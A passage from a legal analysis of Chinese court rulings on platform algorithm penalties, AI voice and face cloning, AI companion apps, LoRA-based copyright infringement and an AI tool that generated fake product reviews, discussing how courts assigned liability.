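Financial penalties on merchants raise the same issues. One e-commerce platform used its own big-data model to rank merchants by product quality and deducted penalty payments from them based on the ranking. It could not explain how the model's logic led to the penalties. 费 does not report the final order, but Zhao said a court may cancel a penalty if the platform can neither prove the violation nor explain how its algorithm identified and graded it.

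Another platform froze the funds of a merchant named Zhou, who sold virtual cards, after a payment company reported that two orders might be fraudulent. The court held that the freeze was justified at first. But the platform gave no end date and kept the money on the ground that the risk remained, without ever checking the orders with the payment company or the cardholders. The court ordered it to release the funds, because a platform that can investigate cannot leave a restriction in place indefinitely. A platform therefore has to keep its explanation for a restriction up to date.

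### What separated the outcomes

The game company and the short-video platform could both prove the violation without asking the court to trust their software, because a judge can directly assess days of unbroken play or suggestive comments. The algorithms only found that evidence. Nobody can tell from reading a short, plain text whether a person wrote it, so the detector's result was the only evidence Tang's platform had. The merchant's case falls in between, since the platform in that case could have inspected the goods.

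The type of legal claim also mattered. Li sued for damage to his reputation, which requires fault, so the site could win by showing that it had been careful, even if it was wrong about him. Tang, Ma and Zheng sued under their contracts, and contract claims in China generally do not require fault. The court asked whether the user had in fact broken the rules, and a platform that could not prove this would lose however careful it had been. If the dating site had kept Li's account blocked and he had sued under his contract, the site would have had to justify the block, and the words in his chats would have been weak evidence of fraud.

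Human review helped only when the reviewers checked the right thing. The dating site's staff found and corrected the mistake. Tang's platform also had human reviewers, but their test could not distinguish human writing from AI writing, so their agreement did not make the software's result more reliable.

The evidence for a penalty seems to have mattered more than its size. The platform lost to Tang over a one-day mute, while Ma and Zheng had their accounts permanently closed. The court examines whether a punishment fits the offence and favours starting with a warning. It still upheld a permanent ban on promoting products for a livestreaming host who repeatedly claimed that probiotics and tea could help with autism or tinnitus, because the host had ignored earlier warnings.

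### The statutory right to an explanation

Since 2021, Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law has given people the right to ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a "material impact" on their rights and interests. They can also refuse a decision made solely by automated means. According to China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021), Article 24 rejects the argument that platforms are not responsible for the results of their algorithms because the technology is neutral.

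Neither summary of Tang mentions Article 24, though the case seems an obvious one for it. The court relied on the contract and on who controlled the evidence, perhaps with good reason, because the article fits the facts awkwardly. Article 73 of the same law defines automated decision-making as software that assesses a person's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status and makes a decision on that basis. Software that monitors how someone plays a game or comments on videos fits that definition well, but a detector that examines one piece of text fits it less well. A platform could also argue that silencing a user for a day has no material impact. Article 24 protects only individuals, so a company that runs an online shop could not use it.

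A contract claim avoids these limits, since it covers companies and minor penalties too. But Article 24 entitles a person to ask for reasons without going to court, whereas Tang's platform faced consequences for its silence only after Tang had sued, which few people would do over one hidden post. At its November press conference, the court tried to close this gap by urging platforms to give reasons whenever they impose a penalty, offer a convenient appeal, and keep the records needed to defend the decision, though this advice is not binding.

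The Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to assess the risks of automated decisions in advance, keep records, and regularly audit their handling of personal data. Those documents would help a court check a platform's explanation, although China Justice Observer points out that the law did not settle how much of their assessments companies must publish.

### How much explanation is enough

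The court requires a "moderate" explanation that a user can understand. It has not asked platforms for source code, which few users or judges could follow. A registry filing unrelated to the decision is not enough, and neither is a reviewer's arbitrary test. The Tang ruling gives little further guidance because the platform offered so little that the court did not have to assess a partial but honest explanation.

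The court's two summaries also differ somewhat on what a platform must explain. In 2025 the court criticised the platform for not explaining the basis for its decision about this particular text, while in 2026 it referred to explaining how the algorithm works in general. A platform could meet the second requirement by sending a standard paragraph to every user whose post it hides, but Tang would not learn from it why the software picked out a few sentences on driving lessons.

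A detector's error rate would be more useful to a judge than either. For example, a detector might catch 90% of AI texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. On a site where one answer in ten is AI-written, 1,000 answers include 100 AI texts, of which it flags 90, and 900 human texts, of which it flags 9. About one flagged answer in eleven is then human-written. If only one answer in a hundred is AI-written, it flags 9 AI texts and about 10 human ones, so more than half of the flagged answers are human-written. The same detector would be fairly good evidence on the first site but too weak to rely on alone on the second.

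Publishing an error rate also does little harm to trade secrets. The best argument for secrecy is that people who know how a detector works can evade it. In the dating case, for example, the court's published summary lists words that triggered the warning, and a fraudster could avoid them. This risk justifies keeping the details from the public but not from a judge, since Chinese courts can hear cases involving trade secrets in private if a party asks. A platform could give the judge the details and give the user a simpler account that includes the error rate, the passages that raised suspicion and the way to appeal.

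### A plausible story and the real cause

Many detectors learn from large numbers of examples and produce a score without reasons. A platform that needed a reason for a lawsuit could look at the flagged text afterwards and write one, for instance that the sentences were unusually even in length. That explanation might sound convincing even if sentence length had no effect on the score.

The court's standard does not fully guard against this. The court rejected the emotion test because it looked unscientific, which shows that judges will question a weak reason. They would find it harder to reject a well-written reason that had nothing to do with the software's decision. The evidence in the game case was safer, because the days of unbroken play would have proved the violation even if the company's software had flagged Ma for some other reason. When the detector's result is the only evidence,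 nothing else supports the penalty if the explanation of that result is false.

An expert could test the platform's explanation by running the detector again on Tang's answer, then changing the feature that the platform blamed, for instance by varying the sentence lengths. If the score hardly moved, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete. The test would work only if the platform had kept the version of the detector it used at the time, which is a good reason for courts to insist on proper records.

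Chinese judges have begun to consider expert examination of algorithms. In *涉嫌人工干预策略的算法鉴定与司法裁量的利益衡平* (2024), Chen Changyi and Liu Silu of the Haidian District People's Court discuss an unfair-competition case about red warnings in search results. The dispute was over whether manual intervention had affected what the search company's algorithm displayed. Chen and Liu argue that expert examination of a "black box" algorithm is necessary and feasible. The Guangzhou courts' shared technical centre could do similar work, and the 2026 Opinion has its own rules on evidence.

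Cost will limit the use of expert examinations, which make sense for a merchant who has lost a large sum but hardly for one hidden post. In small cases, the court's approach in Tang is cheaper because the platform has to justify its decision and loses if it cannot. This approach works well against platforms that give no explanation but is much less effective once they learn to give a good one.

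## The AI companion app and the cloned voice: who answers for a copied person?

Tang could sue the platform under their contract. People whose face or voice appears in a product they have never used have no contract with its maker, so they have to rely on personality rights, which under the Civil Code protect a person's name, likeness, voice, reputation and privacy. The Beijing Internet Court has decided two influential cases on this. In one, an app let its users turn a celebrity into a virtual companion. In the other, a software company built a text-to-speech product from a voice actor's recording, and four other companies helped supply the recording or sell the voice.

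### A celebrity in a bookkeeping app

A mobile bookkeeping app run by a Shanghai company let users create an "AI companion", give it a name and a picture, and choose its relationship to them, such as boyfriend, sister or mother. Many chose the same celebrity, surnamed He, and uploaded photographs of him.

According to the Beijing Internet Court's English summary, the company used one algorithm to group the companions by identity and another to recommend the celebrity to users who had not chosen him. Through the app's "training" function, users submitted text, photographs and animated images that suited the character. Some users helped review the submissions, and software sorted them. During a chat, the app picked items from this material to fit the topic and the character's personality. The court's Chinese summary mentions flirtatious lines and stickers made from the celebrity's photographs.

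The celebrity sued, and the company replied that users had chosen the name, uploaded the pictures and written the lines. Its user agreement prohibited infringement, and it had deleted the companion after he complained. The safe harbour would have made this a strong defence for a company that only hosts what users post.

### Why the company was not a neutral host

The court held the company liable as a content provider because it had organised and encouraged users to produce the infringing material, created the virtual character with them, and used the result in its own service. In the court's view, a company stops being neutral when it builds its own purposes into a product's rules and algorithms and these directly determine whether the core function works. Without its sorting, recommendation and training functions, the app would have held only some photographs with a name attached.

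This goes further than the Haidian court went in iQIYI's case against ByteDance. A clip from *Story of Yanxi Palace* was complete before Toutiao recommended it, so ByteDance was liable only for contributing to its users' infringement. The companion existed only because the company's software assembled it from many users' contributions, so the company was liable for its own infringement, and what it knew about each upload mattered much less. The court in the companion case also reasoned that a software developer is more likely than an ordinary user to be able to get a celebrity's permission for commercial use.

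The weakness of this reasoning is its breadth. Every ranking rule serves somebody's purpose, and the same functions would have worked just as well for an invented character. The court narrowed the test by requiring that the design determine the product's core function, but did not say how much a company must contribute. The bookkeeping app was an easy case because it had promoted the celebrity and collected lines for him. An app that lets a user write a private description of a character would be much harder to classify.

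The court found that the company had infringed the celebrity's rights to his name and likeness. Those rights do not fully cover the harm of letting strangers cast him as their boyfriend and choose what he says, so the court also relied on general personality rights, which protect dignity and personal freedom. It ordered a public apology and 203,000 yuan for economic loss, legal costs and mental distress. The company later withdrew its appeal. China IP Law Update records that the Supreme People's Court made the ruling a typical case in April 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. The argument for liability is stronger against a present-day companion app whose model writes the replies, because its users supply less of the content.

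### From a recording studio to an app

The voice actor, Yin, heard a familiar voice in videos on several popular apps and traced it to a text-to-speech product that read any text users typed in Yin's voice. Yin had never agreed to this. Global Times' *Court rules on China's first AI voice rights case* identifies the platform offering the product as "Magic Sound Workshop".

A media company had commissioned Yin to make recordings and owned the copyright in them. It passed the audio to a software company under a data agreement. The software company built the synthetic voice from a single recording, an audiobook, and offered it for sale on another company's cloud platform. The app operator had a contract with a reseller, which ordered the voice from the software company. The app then accessed the voice through a programming interface, without altering it.

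Yin sued all five companies. The claim was for 600,000 yuan, according to the summary that the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) published for a forum of judges. The court ruled on 23 April 2024.

| Company | Its part | Damages | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media company | Owned the recordings and licensed them for AI use | 250,000 yuan, jointly with the software company | No |
| Software company | Built and sold the synthetic voice | 250,000 yuan, jointly with the media company | Yes |
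| Cloud platform | Hosted the sale | None | No |
| Reseller | Ordered the voice for the app operator | None | No |
| App operator | Offered the voice to users | None | Yes |

The media company did not have to apologise because Yin had asked for an apology only from the software company and the app operator. The court considered the circumstances of the infringement, the price of similar products and how often people had played the material when it set the damages. None of the parties appealed. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) reports that the Supreme People's Court adopted the ruling as a typical case in May 2025.

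### How the court tested the voice

The Civil Code applies its rules on likeness to voices, though it does not list voice as a separate right. The civil-law scholar Wang Liming argued in 2024 that applying these rules makes a voice a legally protected interest. The person must be recognisable from the voice, as they must be from a picture.

The court treated a voice as recognisable if people who have heard it repeatedly or for a long time can link it to a particular person. A synthetic voice qualifies if the general public, or the public in a relevant field, can make that link from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. A voice actor who is well known only to audiobook producers can therefore win under this test. The judges listened to the synthetic voice in court and found it highly consistent with Yin's. They also took into account that the software company had used only Yin's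 voice to build the product.

The media company and the software company argued that they had permission. The court ruled that copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others make a synthetic version of the speaker's voice. Similarly, under the Civil Code, a photographer who owns the copyright in a portrait still needs the sitter's consent to publish it.

### Why the app operator apologised but did not pay

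The app operator, like the software company, had used Yin's voice without consent. It did not have to pay damages, which require fault, because it did not know that consent was missing, had bought the product at a reasonable price and had good reason to believe that the rights had been cleared. The court found no fault in the cloud platform or the reseller either.

An apology does not depend on fault in the same way. Article 995 of the Civil Code lets a victim of a personality rights infringement demand that the infringer stop and apologise. The companies had already withdrawn the product by the time of the judgment, so of these two remedies the court ordered only the apologies. A careful company at the end of a supply chain can therefore lose a product it has paid for, even if it owes the victim no money.

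In both cases the court considered who had shaped the output, who had permission from the person copied, and who could reasonably have checked. The bookkeeping company shaped the companion without permission. In the voice case, the software company shaped the voice with permission from someone other than the person copied. The app operator had no part in shaping the voice and, in the court's view, had no reason to check further.

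### A developer that trusted its contract

A developer might buy recordings from a studio under a contract that expressly allows AI training, and honestly believe that this is enough. The software company was in a similar position, and it lost. The media company could not pass on a permission it did not have. According to WIPO, the court found the software company at fault because it had used the voice without legal authorisation.

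The app operator had trusted its supplier too, and the summaries give no reason why the court excused it but not the software company. The most likely explanation is that the software company knew it was making a particular person's voice say new things. It worked from that person's recording and could have asked for the speaker's signed consent, while the app operator bought a finished voice from a reseller. Zhao Ruigang, a vice-president of the court, told Global Times that AI companies should obtain the speaker's authorisation before they train on a voice, develop a product from it or sell it.

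Good faith should therefore help the developer more if the studio had shown it a consent form on which the speaker's signature was later found to be forged. The developer would have checked for the speaker's own consent, and a court might well not order it to pay damages while still making it withdraw the voice. The studio's contractual promise that it holds all necessary rights would help less against the speaker, although the developer could use it to try to recover its losses from the studio. A former employer is no better placed than a studio to assume consent. In a case People's Daily Online reported in November 2026, the Binjiang District People's Court in Hangzhou found that a company had used an AI version of a former employee's voice without informed consent.

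The Beijing Internet Court held a bookseller jointly liable with an influencer who had promoted its parenting books with a cloned voice. The influencer's video combined lecture footage of Li, a well-known speaker on education, with an AI imitation of Li's voice. The bookseller had commissioned the promotion, profited from it and could review the video under the platform's rules. Because a famous face and voice filled the video, the court held that the bookseller should have asked whether Li had agreed.

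### The voice actor who lost

In December 2024 another court made it much harder for a voice actor to win. Shi, a professional, claimed that the "Meng Shuai" voice in a dubbing app was a clone of Shi's own. Shi submitted four voiceprint reports showing 88% to 95% similarity, according to the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk. The Chengdu Railway Transport No. 1 Primary Court, which is not one of the three internet courts, dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

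The Chengdu court asked whether ordinary members of the public could identify Shi by ear alone and found that they could not, partly because Shi changed delivery to suit each script. It also said that people must tolerate a reasonable degree of similarity between their voices and synthetic ones. In a casebook published by Beijing's law-based governance office, the company's lawyer describes what appears to be the same case. According to the lawyer, the company showed that the voiceprint platform also found more than 60% similarity between a man's voice and a woman's, and the court refused to rely on the platform's results alone.

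The court was right to distrust that tool, but its listening test is harder to defend. Producers who hire voice actors recognise voices that the public does not, and they are the customers an actor loses to a clone. Even the company's lawyer suggests that courts could judge a professional's voice by whether people in the trade would recognise it. The Beijing Internet Court has also accepted recognition by a much smaller group than the public. A man had used AI to turn a photography group member's profile photo into a revealing cartoon and posted it in the group chat. The court found an infringement because the other members could tell who it was from the figure and the conversation.

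The cases also differ in the evidence of what the companies did. Yin's opponent admitted training on Yin's recording, whereas Shi's opponent said it had combined open-source and licensed material. Marks & Clerk criticise the court in Shi's case for not making the company disclose its data. The company did produce a recording contract with someone else and a signed voice authorisation, but these show only that it had one lawful source and do not rule out that it also used Shi's work.

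The Supreme People's Court has since endorsed the Beijing ruling twice as a typical case, and its 2026 Opinion bans unauthorised replicas of recognisable faces and voices and provides for urgent injunctions, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). Recognisability also matters when the claimant is a company. Legal Daily made it the headline point of a report on Shanghai's first unfair-competition case over AI voice imitation, which the operator of a well-known game brought and a court decided in September 2026.

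### Faces that the software removed

On 20 June 2024, two months after Yin's case, the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a face-swapping app. Its operator had turned videos by Liao and Wu, two women known for wearing traditional Chinese dress, into templates that let paying users insert their own faces. In Liao's case, the templates kept her make-up, hairstyle, costume, movements and lighting but showed someone else's face.

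The court held that the operator had not infringed Liao's right to her likeness, because viewers would recognise a different person. Make-up and costumes, unlike a face, can be separated from the person who wears them. However, the court found that the operator had infringed her rights in personal information by collecting footage of her face and processing it without her consent to make the template. Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that the operator was liable even though it had hired another company to do the face-swapping. The court ordered the operator to apologise in writing and pay compensation.

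The right to a likeness depends on what people recognise in the output, but personal information rules also cover the data that went into the software, which could help people in Shi's position. A voice actor who can prove that a developer processed their recordings can bring a personal information claim even if listeners do not recognise the result, and the law presumes that the developer was at fault. Proving that the developer used the recordings is usually the hardest part when a model has learned from many voices.

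### The "pretty journalist"

In a more recent ruling, a producer's inability to show how it had made an image counted against it. An actress found what looked like her face on a character in a 44-episode short drama. The producer said the resemblance was a coincidence, claiming that it had used only prompts such as "pretty journalist" and that the resemblance was "statistically probable" (Cao, 2026, *Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights*). The Beijing Internet Court asked the producer to demonstrate the process, but the demonstration failed because of technical and account problems.

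The court found that two segments used face-swapping. Viewers had identified the actress in their comments, and the judge, Zhao Qi, said that a slightly altered face still infringes if the public can recognise the person. *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) reports that Zhao also found the producer's claims unsupported because it had failed to reproduce its process. Similarly, the platform in Tang's case had to justify its own software's result, whereas the company in Shi's case did not have to open its training data. A producer that keeps its prompts, source images and model versions would have a much better chance of proving that a resemblance was coincidental.

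The court also held the streaming platform liable, although it had only bought the right to show the drama. That is hard to reconcile with the ruling for Yin's app operator, which had also bought a finished product. One difference is that the actress's face was on screen and viewers were naming her, whereas few people could have told the app operator whose voice it was selling. But Zhao also told Cao that technological advances have raised platforms' duty of care, and that a high volume of uploads does not excuse them. A buyer of AI content who relies on the Yin ruling may therefore find that courts now expect more checking than they did in 2024.

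AI has cut the cost of a short-drama episode from about 50,000 yuan to 5,000. In the first three months of 2026, the short-drama platform Hongguo removed 1,718 animated dramas that broke its rules, 670 of them because it suspected they used people's faces without consent. After complaints about *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, Hongguo removed the series and suspended its producer from uploading for 15 days because the producer could not adequately prove it had complied with the rules on faces.

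Hongguo is now reportedly a defendant itself. *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* (Li, 2026) describes Zhao's suit against the platform's operator, its parent company Douyin and an individual, with a hearing listed for November 2026 at the Mentougou District People's Court in Beijing. If Hongguo only carried the dramas, the dispute is likely to centre on whether it should have recognised a famous actress. If it helped to make them, Zhao could use the companion case's reasoning to argue that Hongguo infringed her rights directly.

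## Ultraman images and fake reviews: when is a toolmaker liable for what users generate?

The company behind the celebrity companion built the infringing character from its users' uploads. Most generative tools leave more to the user, so the companies that run them cannot know in advance what people will ask for. A tool that copies a protected character may also draw thousands of harmless pictures the same day. Chinese courts have developed their approach to such tools mainly through three copyright cases about fictional characters and one unfair-competition case about product reviews.

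### A picture on request

Ultraman is the giant hero of a Japanese science-fiction franchise. A Shanghai licensing company holds exclusive rights to the character under license from Tsuburaya Productions. It found that a Chinese website offering AI chat and image generation produced close likenesses of the hero in response to prompts such as "generate an Ultraman Dyna". The website's operator used another company's image model through a programming interface.

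The licensing company sued the operator in the Guangzhou Internet Court for 300,000 yuan. The court ruled on 8 February 2024, just over a month after the filing, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024). It held that the operator had itself infringed copyright. Some of the pictures reproduced Ultraman's distinctive appearance, which infringed the right to copy the work. Others kept part of that appearance and added new features, which infringed the right to adapt it.

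Robert Brauneis, who posted the full Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) judgment online with an English translation, describes it as possibly the first anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, partly support that result. They define providers to include companies that offer AI through a programming interface, and they make providers responsible as producers of online content. Elsewhere, though, they describe providers as offering a service, which suggests a more passive role.

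The court used the interim measures to decide what care the operator should have taken. It expected three precautions:

- a channel through which rights holders could complain
- a warning to users not to infringe other people's rights
- a conspicuous label on AI-generated pictures

A label tells viewers that a picture is not official but does not stop anyone from copying Ultraman, so the other two precautions are more useful to a copyright owner. The court found the operator at fault and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, including the claimant's costs. In setting the amount, the court considered Ultraman's fame, but also the operator's efforts to limit the damage and the small reach of the pictures. It wrote that "it is inappropriate to put excessive obligations on the service providers".

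The operator also had to stop its service from generating close likenesses of Ultraman, for example by filtering keywords. Even a company that cannot alter the model can add a filter at little cost, but users can get around it by describing a silver and red giant without using the name. The court refused the claimant's request to remove Ultraman pictures from the training data because the operator had not trained the model. The company that had trained it was not a defendant, so its model could still generate Ultraman images for other websites.

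The app operator in the voice actor Yin's case also obtained its AI through an interface but did not have to pay damages. The easiest explanation is that its problem was harder to notice. Few people would have recognised Yin's voice, whereas anyone who typed a famous character's name into the Guangzhou website would have seen the problem.

### A platform where users trained the models

The same claimant filed a second suit in Hangzhou on 20 February 2024, twelve days after winning in Guangzhou. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* names the defendant, whose platform let users make and share LoRA models. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) teaches a large image model a new subject by training a small add-on file on a set of pictures, leaving the large model unchanged. Anyone who loads the add-on with the large model can then reliably produce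 that subject in whatever scene they describe.

A user would upload pictures of Ultraman, choose a base model, adjust some settings and publish the resulting add-on. Other users could then select it, type a prompt and get a picture that closely matched the character. The platform showed Ultraman pictures and models on its homepage and listed them under "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024 that the platform had not infringed directly. Users had supplied the pictures and decided what to publish, and there was no evidence that the platform had acted jointly with them. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* translates the court's reasoning that such a platform does not necessarily have to review training images or generated pictures in advance. It is liable for helping its users infringe only if it is at fault.

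The platform argued that it was not at fault. It had adapted open-source models, supplied no training data and, by its own account, set up a procedure for removing infringing content. Its training service also had many lawful uses. The court accepted that the technology was useful but found the platform at fault for several reasons.

Ultraman is famous, and the covers and sample pictures that the platform displayed for the add-ons showed him, so its staff needed no special tools to notice. The Haidian court reasoned similarly about the clips of *Story of Yanxi Palace*.

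The court also relied on how LoRA works. A general image model produces somewhat random results, and its operator can seldom predict which will infringe. An Ultraman LoRA add-on produces Ultraman every time, and other users can reuse it repeatedly. The platform could therefore identify the infringement in advance and intervene by removing one file.

The court also took into account that the platform sold memberships and rewarded users who published models. It contrasted the platform with the developers of the underlying open-source models, who offer a general technology and earn nothing from any particular picture. A company that adapts a model for consumers and charges them for it should know more about how they use it.

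The platform stated in its user agreement that it would not review what users uploaded. According to Hogan Lovells, the evidence did not clearly show that the platform had a prominent complaint channel. After the lawsuit began, the platform blocked some content and added intellectual property checks. The court treated this as proof that the platform could have done so earlier.

The court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons, stop offering them and take effective steps against further infringement. It awarded 30,000 yuan, including costs, out of the 300,000 claimed. It refused to order the deletion of everything connected with Ultraman because, according to Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *News Release* (2025), users may lawfully use the character for study, research or personal enjoyment.

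### The appeal and the limits of unfair competition

The claimant appealed because the court had not found unfair competition. It pointed to 18 pictures and models that only vaguely resembled Ultraman, and argued that the platform had offered training aimed at the character. Winning on this ground might have given the claimant some control over pictures too different from Ultraman to infringe copyright.

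The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court dismissed the appeal on 30 December 2024. It held that unfair-competition law supplements copyright law and should not be used to judge the same conduct twice. It also found that the service was not aimed at Ultraman, because the platform generated images of him only when users supplied Ultraman material.

The trial court thought the platform's late improvements showed that it had neglected its duty, while the appeal court viewed them more favourably, as showing that its business did not depend on infringement. Both inferences are reasonable, because a company can be careless about infringement without having built its business on it. But a platform that has just been sued may wonder whether improving its controls will help or hurt its defence.

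### The Medusa ruling

Lawyers usually group these two rulings with one from an ordinary court, the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai, issued on 3 November 2025. A user had trained a LoRA model on more than twenty images of Medusa, a heroine of the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. The platform's automated review passed the model, the user published it, and others could then generate images of her. The copyright owner sued both the user and the platform.

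The court ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan (30,000 for losses and 20,000 for costs) and cleared the platform. The OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) reproduces Chinese press reports based on the Shanghai High People's Court's account. According to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, the judgment was not yet publicly available.

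The platform had warned users about infringement and had complaint and review mechanisms before the dispute. After receiving the court papers, it removed every Medusa model, updated its keyword filter and passed the complaint on, according to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. The table compares the three rulings, drawing on Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

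| | Guangzhou Internet Court, February 2024 | Hangzhou Internet Court, September 2024, upheld on appeal | Jinshan District People's Court, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users supplied | A prompt naming Ultraman | Ultraman pictures and a trained add-on | Medusa pictures and a trained add-on |
| The company's liability | Direct infringement | Contributory infringement | None |
| The company's precautions | Inadequate | Came only after the lawsuit | In place before the lawsuit |
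| Award, including costs | 10,000 yuan from the company | 30,000 yuan from the company | 50,000 yuan from the user |

The Hangzhou and Shanghai platforms responded similarly once they were sued, so their earlier precautions seem to explain the different outcomes. The Shanghai court accepted the platform's review as reasonable care, even though it had failed to catch Medusa, from a series so popular that its animated version topped Tencent Video's paid chart in the first half of 2025. The Haidian court had looked much harder at whether ByteDance's controls worked.

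Two other differences may help explain the gentler result. None of the accounts describes the Shanghai platform as promoting Medusa on its homepage, as the Hangzhou platform promoted Ultraman. The Shanghai owner had also found and sued the user, so it still received compensation when the court cleared the platform. If the user had been untraceable, the court would have had to hold the platform liable or award nothing.

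### Is the training itself an infringement?

The Hangzhou court said that judges should be lenient about the training of large models. In its view, generative AI learns patterns from existing works and does not usually show those works to the public. Training may therefore count as reasonable use, the Chinese counterpart of fair use, if there is no evidence that it aims to reproduce a work's original expression or harms the owner's legitimate interests. CMS describes the court as stricter about what the models produce.

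The Shanghai court found that the user had infringed copyright by taking the screenshots and by training, publishing and using the add-on. *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, presents the two rulings as opposing approaches, but they are easier to reconcile given the purpose of the training. A general model learns from millions of pictures so that it can draw almost anything, whereas the user trained the add-on to draw Medusa. That falls within the Hangzhou court's exception for training that aims to reproduce a particular work. Whether a model can itself be an infringing copy is a separate question, which also arose in the English case of Getty Images v. Stability AI.

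The courts disagreed about adaptation. The Guangzhou court held that pictures mixing Ultraman's features with new ones infringed the adaptation right. The Shanghai court found no such infringement because the user had not contributed enough creative input for the add-on and its pictures to count as works in the legal sense. Jiang and Wu, in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, criticise the Guangzhou court for not first deciding whether the pictures could have copyright. The question has little effect on damages when copying is proved anyway, but it could matter for pictures that borrow a character loosely.

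### What decided the outcomes

In April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court named three main difficulties in AI cases: establishing the facts, classifying the conduct and assigning responsibility, according to 央视网's *AI换脸明星带货泛滥，维权难点到底在哪？* (2026). The copyright rulings suggest four considerations for assigning responsibility, although no court has ranked them. The 2026 Opinion sets out its own factors for copyright disputes.

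The source of the training data helps to explain why the Guangzhou operator was a direct infringer and the Hangzhou platform was not. Neither had supplied the Ultraman pictures used for training. But a Guangzhou visitor entered only a name, and the service provided the rest. In Hangzhou, a user had to collect pictures and train an add-on before anyone could reliably generate Ultraman. That user was the direct infringer, and the platform had helped with the infringement.

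Li and colleagues conclude from the three cases that a platform is not normally a direct infringer unless it provides infringing training data, directly controls the generation or colludes with users. This principle fits the Guangzhou ruling poorly, since the operator had rented its model and controlled little beyond access to it. It better describes the direction later courts have taken. An ordinary chatbot that draws a famous character from a short prompt is much more like the Guangzhou service than the Hangzhou platform, so its operator cannot safely assume that courts will treat it only as a helper.

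A company can foresee infringement more easily when the output is specific. A file labelled "Ultraman" with his picture on the cover is like an infringing film on a chart of popular films, because the company can see what it is before anyone uses it. With an open prompt box, the company has no such warning unless the prompt includes a famous name.

A company that earns money from its service is held to a higher standard of care, but earnings alone did not decide any of these cases. If earnings were enough, every paid service would be at fault. They matter more when the company makes money from the infringing activity, as the Hangzhou platform did by rewarding users for publishing models.

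These factors bear on whether the company should have known about the infringement. Cheng Nian, a lawyer quoted in one of the reports that OECD reproduces, says a platform could become a content provider if it opened a section for a particular character or steered users towards generating it. The court did not hold the Shanghai platform's anime section against it, but a section called "Medusa" might have led to a different result.

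### A button for writing fake reviews

A later Hangzhou case concerned two companies that steered users towards a harmful result through an AI writing tool they ran jointly. The tool was available as a website, a phone app and a small program inside WeChat. Its menu offered recommendation posts, travel guides and headlines for one named social media platform, written "in line with the tone" of that platform. Users entered a product's name and main features and pressed "one-click creation". Within seconds the tool wrote several hundred words that sounded like a customer's own experience.

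The platform's rules ask users to share real experiences. Its operator sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition. The courts did not name the platform, but *人工智能月刊* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, hides only the middle character of the name, which points to Xiaohongshu (RedNote). The newsletter reports 30 million downloads of the tool.

The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in February 2025 that the companies had not infringed copyright but had competed unfairly. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the finding of unfair competition in August 2025. The companies had to pay 100,000 yuan, including costs. The case became widely known in May 2026, when the press reported it as China's first about AI-written recommendation posts.

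The appeal court considered whether the platform had an interest that competition law protects, whether the companies had behaved improperly, and whether they had harmed the platform, the market and consumers. It found that the platform had spent years and a great deal of money building a collection of authentic posts, which attracted users and merchants. It held that this collection was a competitive interest even though the tool had not copied any posts.

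On the companies' conduct, the court examined four features of the service:

- It generated finished text automatically from simple instructions, so it was a generative AI service.
- Its main commercial use was writing for one platform.
- It led users to publish experiences they had not had.
- It made money from memberships costing between 40 and 168 yuan, according to Jiang (2026), in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*.

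The companies argued that their technology was neutral and that users chose what to generate and where to post it. Zhang Zongbin, a judicial assistant in the case, answered that even if technology is neutral, its application is not. eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* reports that the court found the companies lacked reasonable care in both how they operated the tool and the purpose it served.

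The finding about purpose is the stronger of the two. The tool took the product's name and features as input, but not the user's opinion of it, so any personal impression in the post had to be invented, even if the user was honest and had bought the product. Zhang recommends that providers warn users against false reviews, but a warning would not have solved this. A tool that took users' own accounts of what they had eaten and how they liked it, then tidied up the wording, would serve a legitimate purpose with much the same technology.

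The award was small for a business of this size. Payments from 2,500 customers on the cheapest membership would cover it, and 2,500 is less than one in ten thousand of the reported downloads. The trial court's order to stop probably mattered more to the companies.

### Single-purpose and general tools

The same appeal court had rejected the unfair-competition claim over Ultraman eight months earlier. Copyright law already covered the harm in that case, whereas the harm from the fake reviews did not come from copying. The Ultraman platform was also a general service that users had misused to infringe copyright, while the review tool's menu directed users to generate fake reviews.

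Zhang told China Youth Daily, in *当“种草笔记”由AI生成，还能信吗* (2026), that a general writing tool follows the user's instructions and is not aimed at any particular platform, whereas the disputed tool was aimed at one platform in its menu names, functions and advertising. Xie Yongjiang, who heads a research centre on internet governance and law at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the newspaper that the neutrality defence normally suits general tools with no clear intended use.

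The test depends on design and marketing, which a court can see from screenshots. This avoids the problem the court faced in Tang's case, where the important facts were hidden inside the software. But the test is easy to evade. The companies could delete the platform's name, call the button "lifestyle post" and produce the same text. A court that looked only at names would then have to clear them, so judges will need to consider what the tool does with the information users give it.

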